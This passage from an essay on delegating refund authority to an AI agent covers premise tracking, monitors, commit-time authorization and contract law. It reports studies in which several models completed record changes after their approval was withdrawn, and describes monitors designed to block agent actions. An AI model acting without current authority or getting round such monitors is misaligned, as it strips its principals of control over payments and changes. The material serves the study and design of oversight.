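so an unbroken run of 50 approvals without changes suggests that people aren't reading. To find out, the organisation can have someone else review a few of those drafts from scratch. A manager who makes five grants a year can't use this method, because even a careful reviewer would have a 59% chance of changing nothing important in five drafts.

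If the manager fails the test, the agent can begin with less authority. For example, it could pay no more than $2,000 in total until Sam has gone through the list the next morning and answered the same questions. The agent shouldn't just show the manager the same list again, since she may click through it faster the second time.

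## Checking the assumptions while the agent works

After the manager confirms her list of assumptions and leaves, something has to keep checking it against events for four weeks. The shop can instruct the agent to do this, or it can give the job to a separate program that monitors the agent or to the service that carries out the action, which here is the payment system.

### In the agent's own instructions

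The easiest option is to give the agent an instruction such as "Check the recall list before each day's payments." An agent can read free text, so it may notice things that no fixed rule covers, such as customers quoting a safety notice, but it often doesn't look for them.

*EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and colleagues, 2026) tested this by changing records while agents worked. In one task, Claude Opus 5 had to book a clinic appointment using email, a calendar and a booking site. After the agent had seen a session's location, the site moved the session without announcing it. The researchers ran 16 such bookings three times each, varying what the agent saw just before it confirmed.

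| What the agent saw before confirming | Successful bookings |
|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 0 of 16 |
| A reminder to verify the session, with a link to its record | 2 of 16 |
| The same reminder and link, plus the new location | 15 of 16 |

With the reminder alone, the agent followed the link in only one of 16 runs. It was limited to 48 actions per booking, so showing the location may have helped partly by saving it a few steps.

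In another task, agents approved insurance claims after the reimbursement limit had changed. Opus 5 looked up the policy again in all ten runs without help and got every claim right. Claude Sonnet 5 got one of ten right without help and nine when it saw the current policy again before approving. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from none to five, a difference that could be due to chance. Opus 5 may have done better here than in the clinic because the claims instructions referred to the policy in force at the time of approval, and the clinic instructions didn't. Kadu and colleagues didn't test the wording separately, and they ran each case only once per condition in a simulated workplace.

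These results give the manager another reason to tie her entries to the moment of payment. Better still, the approval screen can show the agent the current value next to the expected one: "Requests for this kettle in the past seven days: 9. Expected: at most 8."

Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi (2026), in *BLINDTOCHANGE*, tested separately whether models with web search could find a change and whether they habitually looked for one. For example, the computer scientist Tony Hoare died in March 2026, after the models' training data ended. Some questions were direct, such as whether Hoare was alive. Others depended on the answer without mentioning him, such as a request for veteran British computer scientists who could write a new foreword to a book. The researchers kept an indirect request only if the model, without search, had recommended the person in all three attempts. If the model then left the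 person out when it could search, it had probably found the news.

With the search tools that providers supply and high reasoning effort, accuracy on deaths fell by a median of 27.5 percentage points between the direct and indirect questions. For people who had left public office, it fell by 15 points, perhaps because models treat officeholders as likely to change. The researchers also ran the models in a common setup that recorded every search and instructed models to search before answering questions that might be time-sensitive. In 13 of 15 combinations of model and effort, at least three quarters of the failures on deaths came from runs in which the model made no search that could have revealed the death.

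More reasoning effort helped mainly by making models search. GPT-5.4's accuracy on indirect questions about deaths rose from 35.5% to 94.5% in the common setup, and newer models may do better still. Phukan and colleagues expect that telling the agent to verify everything its answer relies on would scale poorly. A list of recommended speakers doesn't state that they are alive, so the agent must first work out what it has assumed, and every replacement speaker needs the same checks. An assumption record gives the agent some of its assumptions in advance. In the refund example, the manager has already written down the assumption that there is no recall, so the agent doesn't have to identify it.

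An agent may also see the evidence and keep its old belief, as agents often did in the AGNI tests. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested models in three ways on long chat histories in which a later remark undermined an earlier one without contradicting it outright. For example, a user who cycles to work every day mentions months later that they have broken a leg. The best ordinary model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right in 55.2% of cases overall.

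| Test | The later remark concerns the same fact, such as an address | The change follows indirectly, as with the broken leg |
|---|---|---|
| Asked directly whether the old fact still holds | 92% | 69% |
| Given an ordinary request that depends on it | 71% | 55% |
| Given a question that takes the old fact for granted | 30% | 14% |

A recall is an indirect change, because the agent has to infer from a safety notice that somebody other than the shop may owe the refund. An assumption record can make this inference harder, because its entries are based on the old situation. If the line "Only the shop's own policy decides how a refund works" stays in the record after the recall, the agent may return to the old belief with every new request.

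The agent or the monitor should therefore mark an entry as failed as soon as evidence against it arrives. Chao and colleagues built a memory system that works this way, deciding which old entries are out of date when it stores new information instead of when someone asks a question. GPT-4o mini, an older model, scored 68.0% with the system and 8.7% without it.

### When a check is worth making

Every check takes time that the agent could spend on the task. In *Ask the World Before Acting* (Song and Cai, 2026), GPT-4o mini worked through simulated tasks in which facts kept changing, and each check used one of its limited steps. On tasks with chains of software tools, one version of the agent chose its checks based on how important a fact was, whether the next action depended on it, how long ago it was last checked, and how uncertain the agent was about it. This version ended with 43.1% of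 its beliefs correct, compared with 31.3% for a version that checked at regular intervals.

The agent's own doubts are a poor guide by themselves, because they can't reveal false beliefs it holds confidently. Removing them from the selection raised the share of correct beliefs to 48.8%, but the share of tasks completed fell from 20.5% to 8.2%.

Boutilier (2013), in *Approximately Optimal Monitoring of Plan Preconditions*, gives a rule for deciding whether a check is worth its cost. Let $p$ be the probability that the assumption has failed, $v_{\text{repaired}}$ the value of the best plan if the agent finds out now, and $v_{\text{failed}}$ the value if it carries on and finds out the hard way. A check with a reliable source is worth

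$$p \times (v_{\text{repaired}} - v_{\text{failed}})$$

Suppose there is a 1 in 500 chance that a recall begins on a given day. If 57 requests arrive that day, paying them all could cost the shop up to $28,500. Checking for a recall before making the day's payments is then worth up to $57, while looking up a public list costs a few cents at most.

When the agent checks also matters. Boutilier points out that a driver gains little from checking for a traffic jam hours before reaching the road, if a good detour will still be available later. The refund agent likewise gains little from checking the list in the morning, because the bank doesn't pay until night.

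### In a separate monitor

A monitor is a program that checks the agent's proposed actions against facts the agent doesn't supply, and it can block those actions. In a retail example from *Agents as Software* (2026), a monitor blocks an agent's refund because nobody has verified that the customer returned the goods. The agent then changes its plan and asks for confirmation of the return. A monitor can also keep a running total across many actions, so it can check an assumption such as 30 requests a week.

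The agent shouldn't be able to persuade the monitor to allow a step. In *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026), a small language model handles a computer incident and proposes steps such as collecting diagnostics or deleting data. The surrounding software checks whether there is a valid approval, and the monitor doesn't see the model's notes. The monitor blocked the destructive step both when the approval was missing and when it was out of date. These were single demonstrations, so they show how the design works but not how reliable it is.

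In 1998 Veloso, Pollack and Cox proposed building monitors for a plan's assumptions automatically from the reasons behind the planner's decisions, as *An Architectural Approach to Ensuring Consistency in Hierarchical Execution* (2011) recounts. The entries in the manager's record suit this approach because each already includes an indicator, a range and a source.

Simple monitors add almost no running time, but they catch only the problems their rules describe. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) tested one that reads an agent's logs without calling a language model and detects only errors in carrying out tool calls. The monitor took a median of 7 microseconds per run, compared with 3.6 seconds for the agent's model. In one live comparison, it withheld the agent's answers to 186 tasks. An agent without the monitor got 100 of these tasks wrong, fewer than the roughly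 130 expected among 186 tasks picked at random. Some of that gap came from variation between runs, but the monitor clearly wasn't singling out wrong answers.

A monitor can also approve an action just before the situation changes. If it checks the recall list at 5 pm and the manufacturer announces the recall at 6 pm, the night's payments still go out.

### In the service that carries out the action

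The payment service is the last place where anyone can stop a refund. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, proposes that such a service check an agent's authority in the same indivisible step in which it makes the change. Under this method, called commit-time authorization, an action goes through only if at least one complete justification for it is current. A justification can have five parts:

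- **Grant:** a live approval that covers exactly this action.
- **Premises:** the outside facts that the approval relied on, such as the version of a document.
- **Dependencies:** other steps that must finish first.
- **Binding:** evidence that the request matches the approved action.
- **Eligibility:** permission to use this route, for example because nobody has cancelled the task.

Every justification needs a grant and a binding, and the service's policy states which other parts an action requires. If $J$ stands for a justification and $s$ for a required part, the rule is

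$$\exists J \; \forall s : \; \text{part } s \text{ of } J \text{ is current}$$

so a single justification must have all its parts in order.

Suppose someone gives an agent approval 3 to change the status of a support ticket, which is then at version 7. Someone edits the ticket, creating version 8. A colleague issues approval 4 for the new version and later withdraws it, but nobody withdraws approval 3.

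| | Is the approval live? | Was it given for version 8? |
|---|---|---|
| Approval 3 | Yes | No, for version 7 |
| Approval 4 | No | Yes |

Commit-time authorization refuses the change because neither approval is both live and for the current version. Approval 3 is live, but only approval 4 is for version 8. A careless service might check the two conditions separately, find an approval that meets each one, and let the change through. If the colleague reinstated approval 4, the change could go ahead.

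The manager's grant during the recall is like approval 3. Nobody has withdrawn it, but she gave it for a shop with no recall under way.

Santos-Grueiro also tested whether agents would respect such changes without enforcement. Five models each worked on 18 tasks that ended in a lasting change to a record. The instructions allowed the change only while the approval and the conditions behind it still held. Partway through, Santos-Grueiro withdrew the approval or changed one of those conditions. Each model had 36 runs with no signal, 36 with a notice of the change and 36 with a tool to look up the current status. The table shows how often the models completed the task without authority.

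| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 26 | 15 | 26 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |

The totals for Fable 5 are smaller because its provider's safety filter blocked some requests. Twelve of Qwen's 15 failures with a notice happened because it submitted the change before the notice could arrive.

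These results resemble those from the clinic bookings. Most models acted correctly when they saw the new information, but only GPT-5.6 Sol benefited much from a tool for looking it up. It used the tool after the change in 34 of 36 runs, while Sonnet 5.5 did so in 12. Even without a signal, the agents could have found 14 of the 36 changes with their ordinary reading tools. GPT-5.6 Sol still acted without authority in eight of these 14, and Sonnet 5.5 in nine.

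When the service enforced the rule, no unauthorised change went through, which follows from the design. The extra software added less than a millisecond on average to requests that took about 50. A bigger drawback is that the service may refuse legitimate actions. In one set of tests, each approval covered a whole record, so an edit to a field the agent had never read led to three or four refusals per model. When 16 workers tried to change the same record at once, only one succeeded, because the first change created a new version. A shop would have the same problem if it tied each approval to its entire refund log, since every refund changes the log. It should tie the approval only to the facts that matter, such as the product's recall status.

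The guarantee doesn't cover facts that the policy omits, as Santos-Grueiro acknowledges. A payment service whose policy mentions only receipts and the $500 cap will pay all 400 refunds during the recall. The assumption record can supply the missing facts, but the service also needs a trusted source for each one. A government recall list can confirm that a kettle isn't under recall, but no such source can confirm that "these are ordinary returns".

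### Which assumption to check where

| Place | Catches | Misses | Costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's instructions | Anything the agent reads and recognises as relevant, including customers' reasons | Changes it doesn't look for, and changes it sees but doesn't act on | Almost nothing to set up, but each check uses some of the agent's time |
| A separate monitor | Totals, counts and skipped steps | Whatever its rules leave out, and changes after its check | Someone must write the rules and connect the sources |
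| The service that acts | Any listed fact that is false at the moment of action | Facts the policy omits | Changes to the service, and some needless refusals |

None of the three helps if an ordinary week and a recall week look identical in everything the shop's systems can read.

The manager can divide the work accordingly. A monitor should count requests, because counting needs no judgement and an agent may lose track over four weeks. The agent should read customers' reasons, since only it can tell that "the lid came off" and "I saw the notice" may concern the same fault. The payment service would be the best place to check the recall list, but a small shop probably can't change its payment service. It could instead run the monitor just before each day's payments go out, to minimise the time between check and payment.

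### Setting the threshold for refund requests

The monitor needs to know how many requests are too many. If requests arrive independently at a steady average of 30 a week, the weekly count $X$ follows a Poisson distribution:

$$P(X = k) = \frac{30^k e^{-30}}{k!}$$

The false-alarm rate for a threshold $T$ is the chance that an ordinary week exceeds it:

$$P(X > T) = \sum_{k=T+1}^{\infty} \frac{30^k e^{-30}}{k!}$$

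Factories use a similar calculation to decide when a count of defects needs investigating. Iowa State University's *IE 361 Module 30* (2015) sets the limits at three standard deviations from the mean. The standard deviation of a Poisson count is the square root of its mean, so the shop's limits would be

$$30 \pm 3\sqrt{30} \approx 14 \text{ and } 46$$

Factories want false alarms to be rare because they disrupt production. According to Maghsoodloo, these limits produce false alarms in about 0.27% of samples under a normal distribution. A threshold of 42 is more sensitive than the factory rule, and the manager's threshold of 60 is much less sensitive.

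In the week of the recall, 400 requests arrive, or about 57 a day. The table compares a count that restarts every Monday with a rolling count of the past seven days, assuming the requests arrive evenly around the clock from midnight on Monday.

| Alarm goes off at | False alarms in ordinary weeks (weekly count) | Time to alarm, weekly count | Time to alarm, rolling count |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 42 requests | 1.5%, or one week in 67 | 18 hours | 6 hours |
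| More than 60 requests | 0.00004%, or one week in 2.2 million | 26 hours | 14 hours |

The rolling count is faster because it already stands at about 30 when the recall begins. After $t$ days it has reached roughly

$$30 + \left(57 - \tfrac{30}{7}\right)t$$

since new requests enter the count while last week's drop out.

The eight hours between the two weekly alarms matter because the bank pays refunds overnight. With a weekly count and a threshold of 60, the bank pays the first day's refunds before the alarm goes off, but with a rolling count and the same threshold, the agent has until the evening to hold them.

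A rolling count has more opportunities to set off a false alarm by chance. In ordinary times it would pass 42 about 0.22 times a week on average (30 multiplied by the probability of a count of exactly 42), though several of these crossings may come from one busy spell. It would pass 60 about once in 70,000 weeks.

The very low rates depend on the Poisson assumption, which is a guess about the shop. Last year's range of 18 to 44 is about what the distribution predicts for a year of ordinary weeks. But a big sale or a delivery of faulty zips would cause clusters of returns and make false alarms more common than the table suggests. Near Christmas, the manager would need a different mean.

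Neither threshold replaces the limit of eight requests for one product. In the main recall, the ninth request for the kettle arrives after about four hours. In the small recall, even if all 20 extra requests came in the same week, the total would exceed 60 only about 3% of the time. It would exceed 42 about 92% of the time, but that alarm wouldn't identify the product.

### Responding to a violated premise

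When an assumption fails, the agent can respond in four ways, which it can also combine:

- **Continue and report:** keep approving refunds and tell Sam what has changed.
- **Narrow the authority:** stop refunds on the affected product, or lower the cap, and carry on with the rest.
- **Pause:** hold every refund.
- **Ask:** put a question to someone who can decide.

The choice depends partly on what a wrong payment would cost compared with a delay. Let $p$ be the probability that the assumption has really failed, $L$ the loss from paying a refund the shop doesn't owe, and $D$ the cost of making a customer wait. Holding the refund is better if

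$$p \times L > D$$

If a wrong refund loses $200 and a day's delay costs $5 in goodwill, the agent should hold a refund when there is more than a 2.5% chance that the assumption has failed.

The threshold affects this probability. If a large recall hits the shop in one week out of 100 and always sets off the alarm, then the chance that a weekly count above 42 means a recall is

$$\frac{0.01 \times 1}{0.01 \times 1 + 0.99 \times 0.015} \approx 40\%$$

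For a count above 60, it is over 99.9%. These inputs are invented, and an alarm can have other causes. Still, they show that even the less reliable alarm can justify holding a payment overnight, because a day's delay does little harm. It wouldn't justify stopping all refunds until the manager returns.

The agent should also consider whether it can still undo the action. It can continue and report until the day's payments are due to go out, but then it has to hold the doubtful ones.

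The right response also depends on how much of the work relies on the failed assumption. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) describes the strictest response, in which a monitor halts a robot at any violation and rejects every later action. That makes sense if the next movement could injure someone. A recall affects only one product, so narrowing the agent's authority is enough. But if the sales records were wrong, every refund would be in doubt and the agent should pause them all.

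An agent that stops can also cause serious harm, as Waymo's cars did when they waited at junctions where the traffic lights had lost power. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warns that hundreds of stationary robotaxis could get in the way during an earthquake, flood or fire. One stopped car is only a nuisance, but a city can be blocked when a whole fleet stops for the same reason. Similarly, if the refund agents at a chain of 50 shops all paused at the same alarm, thousands of customers could be left without their money on the same morning.

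The event that makes an assumption false may also stop the agent from reaching anyone to ask about it. The San Francisco power cut knocked out mobile networks as well as traffic lights, according to Axios, so Waymo's cars needed help when it was harder to reach. Waymo eventually told the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves, as Smart Cities Dive reports. An agent likewise needs a safe default for when nobody answers, similar to a car's minimal risk condition. An agent handling refunds can hold the money, but one that orders a hospital's oxygen should probably keep ordering the usual amount while it tries to reach someone.

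Agents find an acceptable alternative more reliably if someone has named it. In another experiment by Santos-Grueiro, coding agents lost permission to publish their work to the live version of a program. Their instructions told them to use a separately approved test version if this happened. In 12 runs across GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable 5 and Sonnet 5.5, a protected service refused the live publication without prior notice. The agents used the test version in 11 of those runs and stopped in the other.

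In the earlier ticket and record tasks, the agents had to find a permitted way forward themselves, for example by renewing an approval's outdated premise. Each model had 42 runs in which this was possible. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 30, Sonnet 5.5 in 16 and Qwen in 9. These results support writing a fallback into each entry, as the manager has done.

She also has to decide who may end a pause. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a system in which a relevant change in the situation suspends the agent's work, which can resume only after a fresh check against the current facts. The shop could sensibly let the agent resume by itself after a temporary loss of information, such as an outage of the supplier inbox, if the check finds no problem. After a recall, only Sam should restart refunds on the kettle. A drop in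 requests to 30 a week wouldn't show that the recall is over, since most of the owners may have claimed already.

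## Premises that cannot be written down

However carefully the manager prepares, she will rely on some premises that she leaves off her list. A tacit premise is one that a principal relies on without having put it into words. It may be too obvious to mention, it may never have occurred to her, or she may know it in a way she can't express.

### Why a premise goes unrecorded

The manager has never told anyone that a customer gets only one refund per purchase. She relies on this every day, so it doesn't occur to her to mention it. An agent that lists the assumptions its plan depends on may well ask her about it, and she can then confirm it in seconds.

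The recall was different because she hadn't thought about recalls at all, so asking what she takes for granted would not have brought it up. A premortem might have, especially with Sam's help. Her range for weekly requests also covers it.

Suppose that at the counter she turns away about one return in fifty because something about it bothers her, and that she is usually right. If someone asks for her rule, she mentions nervousness, but plenty of honest customers are nervous. She can't write down what bothers her, but she can convey part of it with examples. She could mark 20 old requests that bothered her and 20 that didn't, then have the agent sort another 20 and see whether it agrees with her. If she is reacting to tone of voice, though, the agent can't learn that from emails.

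| Why the premise is missing | Example | What can reach it | What probably won't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too obvious to mention | One refund per purchase | The agent's draft, a trial run, questions from a newcomer | Stories about dramatic failures |
| Never thought of | A product recall | A premortem with other people, a range for the normal case | Asking the manager what she assumes |
| Not expressible in words | Her sense that a return is a scam | Marked examples, or leaving the decision to her or Sam | Any list |

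People can omit the same fact for different reasons. The manager had never thought about who pays for recalled goods, while Sam, who had been through a recall, might have found the answer too obvious to mention.

### Arguments that no list can be complete

In 1977 the computer scientist John McCarthy described what researchers now call the qualification problem. A program's plan to cross a river in a rowboat works only if the boat has oars and rowlocks, none of them is broken, and they fit each other. However many conditions a programmer adds, somebody can think of another. A well-known later example is a potato in the tailpipe, which can stop a car from starting but which nobody checks for first.

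McCarthy did not propose a longer list. He proposed circumscription, a form of reasoning in which a program assumes that the facts it has are all the relevant ones. In a common version, the programmer writes a single rule with a general exception:

$$\text{Boat}(x) \land \neg \text{Abnormal}(x) \rightarrow \text{CanCross}(x)$$

A program can be given the rule that a boat can cross a river unless something is abnormal about the boat. The program assumes that nothing is abnormal unless its facts imply otherwise. If its facts come to include that the oars are missing and that missing oars are an abnormality, it withdraws the conclusion that the boat can cross. In *Circumscription*, McCarthy (1996) calls such conclusions conjectures and suggests that a cautious program might look for more facts before acting on its plan.

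The refund agent could work the same way. With circumscription, the manager wouldn't have to list everything that must go right, but the agent would still have to recognise which events matter to her, including that a safety notice is an abnormality.

The qualification problem also proves less than it may seem to. Possible conditions are endless, but most of them are very unlikely to fail or would do little damage. Let $p_i$ be the probability that condition $i$ fails and $L_i$ the resulting loss. If each loss counts towards only one condition, the total expected loss can't exceed what the shop has to lose, so the sum is finite. For any amount $\varepsilon$, however small, there is then a finite list of $N$ conditions that leaves out less than that amount:

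$$\sum_{i > N} p_i L_i < \varepsilon$$

A recall probably belongs on this list, but the potato doesn't. The formula doesn't determine how long the list should be or what goes on it, and the manager can't rank a condition she has never thought of. There is no end to conditions like the rowlocks and the potato, so she can't write a complete list, but she may still be able to write down the few that are likely to fail and would be expensive if they did.

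The philosopher John Searle made a related argument about language. Someone who orders a hamburger doesn't add that it mustn't arrive encased in solid plastic. "Cut the grass" and "cut the cake" call for different actions, although "cut" has the same literal meaning in both. Adding sentences to exclude the wrong readings doesn't solve the problem, because the new sentences need interpreting too. Searle concluded that understanding depends on what he called the Background, a set of abilities and habits that are not beliefs or rules.

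This argument is strong against writing a rule book for a reader with no common sense, but weaker against writing a short list for a language model, which has learned from human writing that people want to eat their hamburgers and receive their refunds as money. The model is more likely to lack information about local habits, such as what this shop does when a regular customer has lost a receipt.

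Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". One of his examples was cycling. A cyclist who begins to fall to one side steers towards that side, and Polanyi worked out that, for a given angle of imbalance, the curvature of the turn has to be inversely proportional to the square of the speed. Hardly any cyclist knows this rule, and learning it doesn't help anyone stay upright.

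Polanyi also pointed out that people can recognise a face without being able to describe it. He explained that the police dealt with this by giving witnesses a large collection of pictures of noses, mouths and other features, so that a witness who couldn't describe a nose could still pick it out. The manager's marked requests would work for the same reason. She can sort cases without being able to state a rule, as long as the cases show whatever she is responding to.

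In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories that were trying to build a new type of laser. None succeeded using written accounts alone, and those that succeeded had been in contact with people who had already built one. For instance, the length of one electrical lead mattered, and a circuit diagram doesn't show how long a lead is.

One sentence could have conveyed the length of the lead, although people often cite this study to show that some knowledge can't be written down. Collins later distinguished this kind of knowledge, which people could state but don't, from bodily skills and from knowledge that people pick up only by living in a society. Customers' sense of how long it is reasonable to wait for a refund in December is closer to the social kind. It varies between places and changes over time, so a written figure goes out of date. But much of what seems impossible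 to put into words has just never been said, and a good question can bring it out.

The legal scholar Lon Fuller described an absent-minded professor who steps from his office into the hall while reading a book. The professor relies on the floor being there without considering that somebody might have removed it. The example shows that people can depend on a premise without thinking about it, but this premise, "there is a floor", is easy to write down.

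Wirtz (2012), in *Revolting Developments*, finds a similar example from another scholar a poor guide to what people assume about rare events. Everyone who walks into a room counts on the floor being there, but a person who has never considered recalls may have no view about them. A court deciding what someone assumed has to settle whether the person had such a view, but the manager doesn't, because her record depends only on whether the truth would have changed her grant.

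### Agreeing on outcomes instead of events

Economists who study contracts have a similar problem with unforeseen contingencies, events that the parties did not or could not describe when they signed. Dekel et al. (1998) explain how such an event differs from one to which the parties gave zero probability. People who are certain that nothing outside their contract will happen see no harm in leaving other events out, so the near future being easier to foresee would give them no reason to prefer a short-term contract. A person who chooses a short-term contract for this reason knows that she is missing something, even if she can't say what.

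The manager can act on the same knowledge without naming any event, by granting authority for one week at a time and having Sam renew it every Friday. The renewal helps only if Sam reviews what happened that week, and in the main recall much of the money could be gone before Friday.

Maskin and Tirole (1999) argue in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts* that parties who can foresee how well off they might end up don't need to describe the events that could lead to those outcomes. They can write the contract in terms of payoffs and fill in the physical details later.

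For example, suppose a factory orders a machine that nobody has designed yet. Neither the factory nor the builder can describe the possible designs, but both expect that one will be worth $100,000 to the factory and cost $60,000 to build, while another will be worth $80,000 and cost $70,000. They can agree now to trade whichever design produces the larger gain, here $40,000 instead of $10,000, at a price of $80,000, and identify that design once both exist.

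To write this generally, number the future options $k = 1, 2, \dots, m$, and let $v_i(k, y_i)$ be party $i$'s payoff from option $k$ together with a payment $y_i$. The parties know these payoffs in advance, but not what the numbers stand for. Later they learn a key $\sigma$ that matches each number to a real action, so that

$$u_i(\sigma(k), y_i) = v_i(k, y_i)$$

where $u_i$ is the payoff from the real action. The contract chooses a number, and the key turns the number into a machine.

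An outsider can't check the key, so the seller might present the worse design as the better one. Maskin and Tirole therefore have the parties make proposals and claims after the event, under rules that make honesty each side's best strategy. They also need the parties to share beliefs about the probabilities of the payoffs, and both to learn the facts afterwards. In the basic version, the parties must also be able to commit not to renegotiate. Maskin (2002), in *On indescribable contingencies and incomplete contracts*, restates the argument for parties who dislike risk.

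Maskin and Tirole's theorem also requires that the best contract not have to distinguish between situations that differ only in ways that leave everyone's preferences unchanged. A familiar kind of delegation breaks this condition. An employer who can't observe effort may want to pay according to profit, even though the level of profit doesn't change how anyone values money. Maskin and Tirole give this standard principal-agent model as an example their theorem doesn't cover.

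They accept that the cost of describing events matters in practice, and they don't claim that people can write such contracts. They criticize theories in which people can calculate all their future payoffs but have to leave events out of the contract. Tirole (1999), in *Incomplete Contracts*, describes this as a tension between assuming rationality and assuming transaction costs.

Other theorists have questioned the procedure for getting honest answers. *Subgame Perfect Implementation with Almost Perfect Information and the Hold-Up Problem* examines a well-known type of procedure that works when both parties know the facts exactly, but may not produce even approximately true answers when their information differs slightly. *Unforeseen Contingencies* presents a model in which people can calculate their expected payoffs but no advance description comes close to capturing the events that matter,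 so knowing the stakes may not help in writing the list of assumptions.

For the manager, the largest gap is that she has to foresee the payoffs. That is often easier than foreseeing causes, because many different events lead to the same few outcomes. She knows that an ordinary refund costs the shop little, since most returned goods go back on the shelf. She could therefore record the assumption that "we can resell most of what comes back, or the supplier gives us credit for it." A recalled kettle contradicts this assumption, as would a batch of counterfeit handbags or contaminated face cream, and she doesn't need to have imagined any of them.

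The agent can check this entry against the stockroom's records only after the goods arrive, so the entry would work best if the agent waited for the goods before paying.

### What the law supplies

Courts have to deal with missing premises after the damage has happened. American contract law can release a party when an event makes a promise impracticable or defeats its main purpose, if the party was not at fault and the event's "non-occurrence" was "a basic assumption on which the contract was made".

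Wirtz traces the doctrine to *Taylor v. Caldwell*, an English case from 1863. Someone had booked a London music hall for a concert, and it burned down before the event. The contract didn't mention fire, but the court excused the owner because both sides had agreed on the basis that the hall would exist. A few years later, a builder in Minnesota had a building collapse twice because the site was quicksand. The court held him to his promise because he could have made it conditional and hadn't.

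In *Impossibility, Impracticability, and Frustration*, Eisenberg (2010) proposes treating a tacit assumption much like a written one. A court should normally grant relief if both parties took some circumstance as certain without saying so, they were wrong, and the mistake would have justified relief if they had put the assumption into words.

Wirtz objects that nobody can reliably tell what the other party took for granted. In one Arizona case, the buyers of desert leases planned to grow jojoba, which needed a lot of water, and then found that wells there couldn't reach any. The trial judge decided that the sellers had also assumed there was water. Wirtz sees no evidence for this, because the sellers may have thought the buyers were gambling. He would ask only whether the disappointed party's assumption was reasonable.

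Courts also want a large departure from what the parties expected. When Egypt closed the Suez Canal, a ship carrying wheat to Iran had to travel about 3,000 miles further, which added about $44,000, or 14%, to a $306,000 contract. The court refused relief. Another court excused a contractor whose gravel digging became about ten times as expensive when he reached the water table. Dagan and Somech (2021), in *When Contract's Basic Assumptions Fail*, draw the line partly by whether the parties shared the assumption that failed. A shared assumption fails if the state forbids a manufacturer to operate, but not if new rules only make production more expensive, because parties don't share assumptions about each other's profits.

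People who rely on this doctrine are usually disappointed. *An Economic Perspective on Contractual Excuse* (Johnston, 2025) finds that American courts rarely excused anyone from a contract because of business restrictions during the COVID-19 pandemic. When they did, they relied on a clause in the contract rather than the default rules, so a party with an important premise was better off having written something down.

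Agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of others, is closer to the manager's situation and requires less. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), an agent's authority ends when circumstances arise from which the agent "should reasonably conclude that the principal no longer would assent". If a collector tells a dealer to buy silver and the price doubles overnight, the dealer should probably stop, even though the collector never mentioned a price. A human assistant who received 400 requests about a recalled kettle and knew the manufacturer would have paid would arguably have lost the authority to approve them, even if they fell within the $500 cap.

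A principal can also agree in advance to conduct that would otherwise be disloyal, such as an agent earning a commission from a supplier. The American Law Institute limits this consent to specific acts, or to types of act that one could reasonably expect in the ordinary course of the relationship, so a broad permission doesn't cover extraordinary events.

Even with these rules, the shop may not get the money back. An agent can keep what lawyers call apparent authority after its real authority has ended, as long as outsiders can reasonably believe it is still authorised. A customer who receives an approval from the shop's usual refund address has no reason to doubt it, so the shop may have to honour it.

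A default rule published by UNIDROIT, an intergovernmental body that drafts model commercial law, can push an agent the other way. It allows an agent to do everything necessary in the circumstances to achieve the purposes of the grant. In a recall, an agent that thinks the purpose is happy customers could use this rule to justify continuing, even though the American rule gives it a reason to stop.

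The Restatement defines an agent as a person, so its rules don't apply directly to software. More importantly, its rule on changed circumstances works only if the agent notices the change and can judge what the principal would want. An experienced assistant can often do both, but an AI agent can fail at either, and the manager can't rely on a judge to make up for that failure after the bank has paid.

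### Recording the setting: inverse reward design

A principal can record the setting in which she wrote her instructions instead of listing her premises. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) works out a formal version of this for robots. A reward function gives a robot points for what happens, and the robot tries to score as many as it can. The paper treats the function an engineer writes, called the proxy, as evidence of what she wants rather than the definition of it.

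In their example, an engineer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She expects only dirt and grass, so her reward function doesn't account for lava. When the robot encounters lava, it may drive straight in if it takes the function literally.

The method assumes that Alice is more likely to choose a proxy the better it would make the robot behave, by her true standards, in the setting she has in mind. In symbols,

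$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, w^{*\top} \tilde\phi\right)$$

The list $\tilde w$ holds the weights she wrote for the terrains, $w^*$ holds the weights she really means, and $\tilde M$ is the setting she had in mind. The list $\tilde\phi$ gives how much of each terrain the robot would cross in that setting if it followed $\tilde w$, so $w^{*\top}\tilde\phi$ is the true score of that behaviour. The number $\beta$ measures how good she is at choosing weights.

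The robot then reasons backwards from the proxy to what she might mean:

$$P(w \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \propto \frac{\exp\left(\beta\, w^{\top} \tilde\phi\right)}{\tilde Z(w)}\, P(w)$$

$P(w)$ is what the robot believed about her wishes before it saw the proxy. $\tilde Z(w)$ sums the numerator over all the proxies she could have written, which corrects for wishes that would score well whatever she wrote.

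Alice's setting has no lava, so the lava entry in $\tilde\phi$ is zero for every possible proxy, and the weight of lava drops out of both the numerator and the denominator. If the robot's earlier beliefs about lava were independent of its beliefs about other terrain, they stay unchanged, even though the robot learns a good deal about grass from the proxy.

The robot still has to decide how to act on this. Suppose it gains 20 points for reaching the target and loses one for each square of dirt it crosses. A short route crosses four squares of dirt and one of lava, and a long route crosses eight squares of dirt. The robot assigns equal probability to a square of lava being worth −10, 0 or +10.

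| Route | Lava is worth −10 | Lava is worth 0 | Lava is worth +10 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 6 | 16 | 26 | 16 | 6 |
| Long | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |

A robot that maximises its average score takes the short route, as if it had no doubts. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have it choose the route $\xi$ with the best worst case instead:

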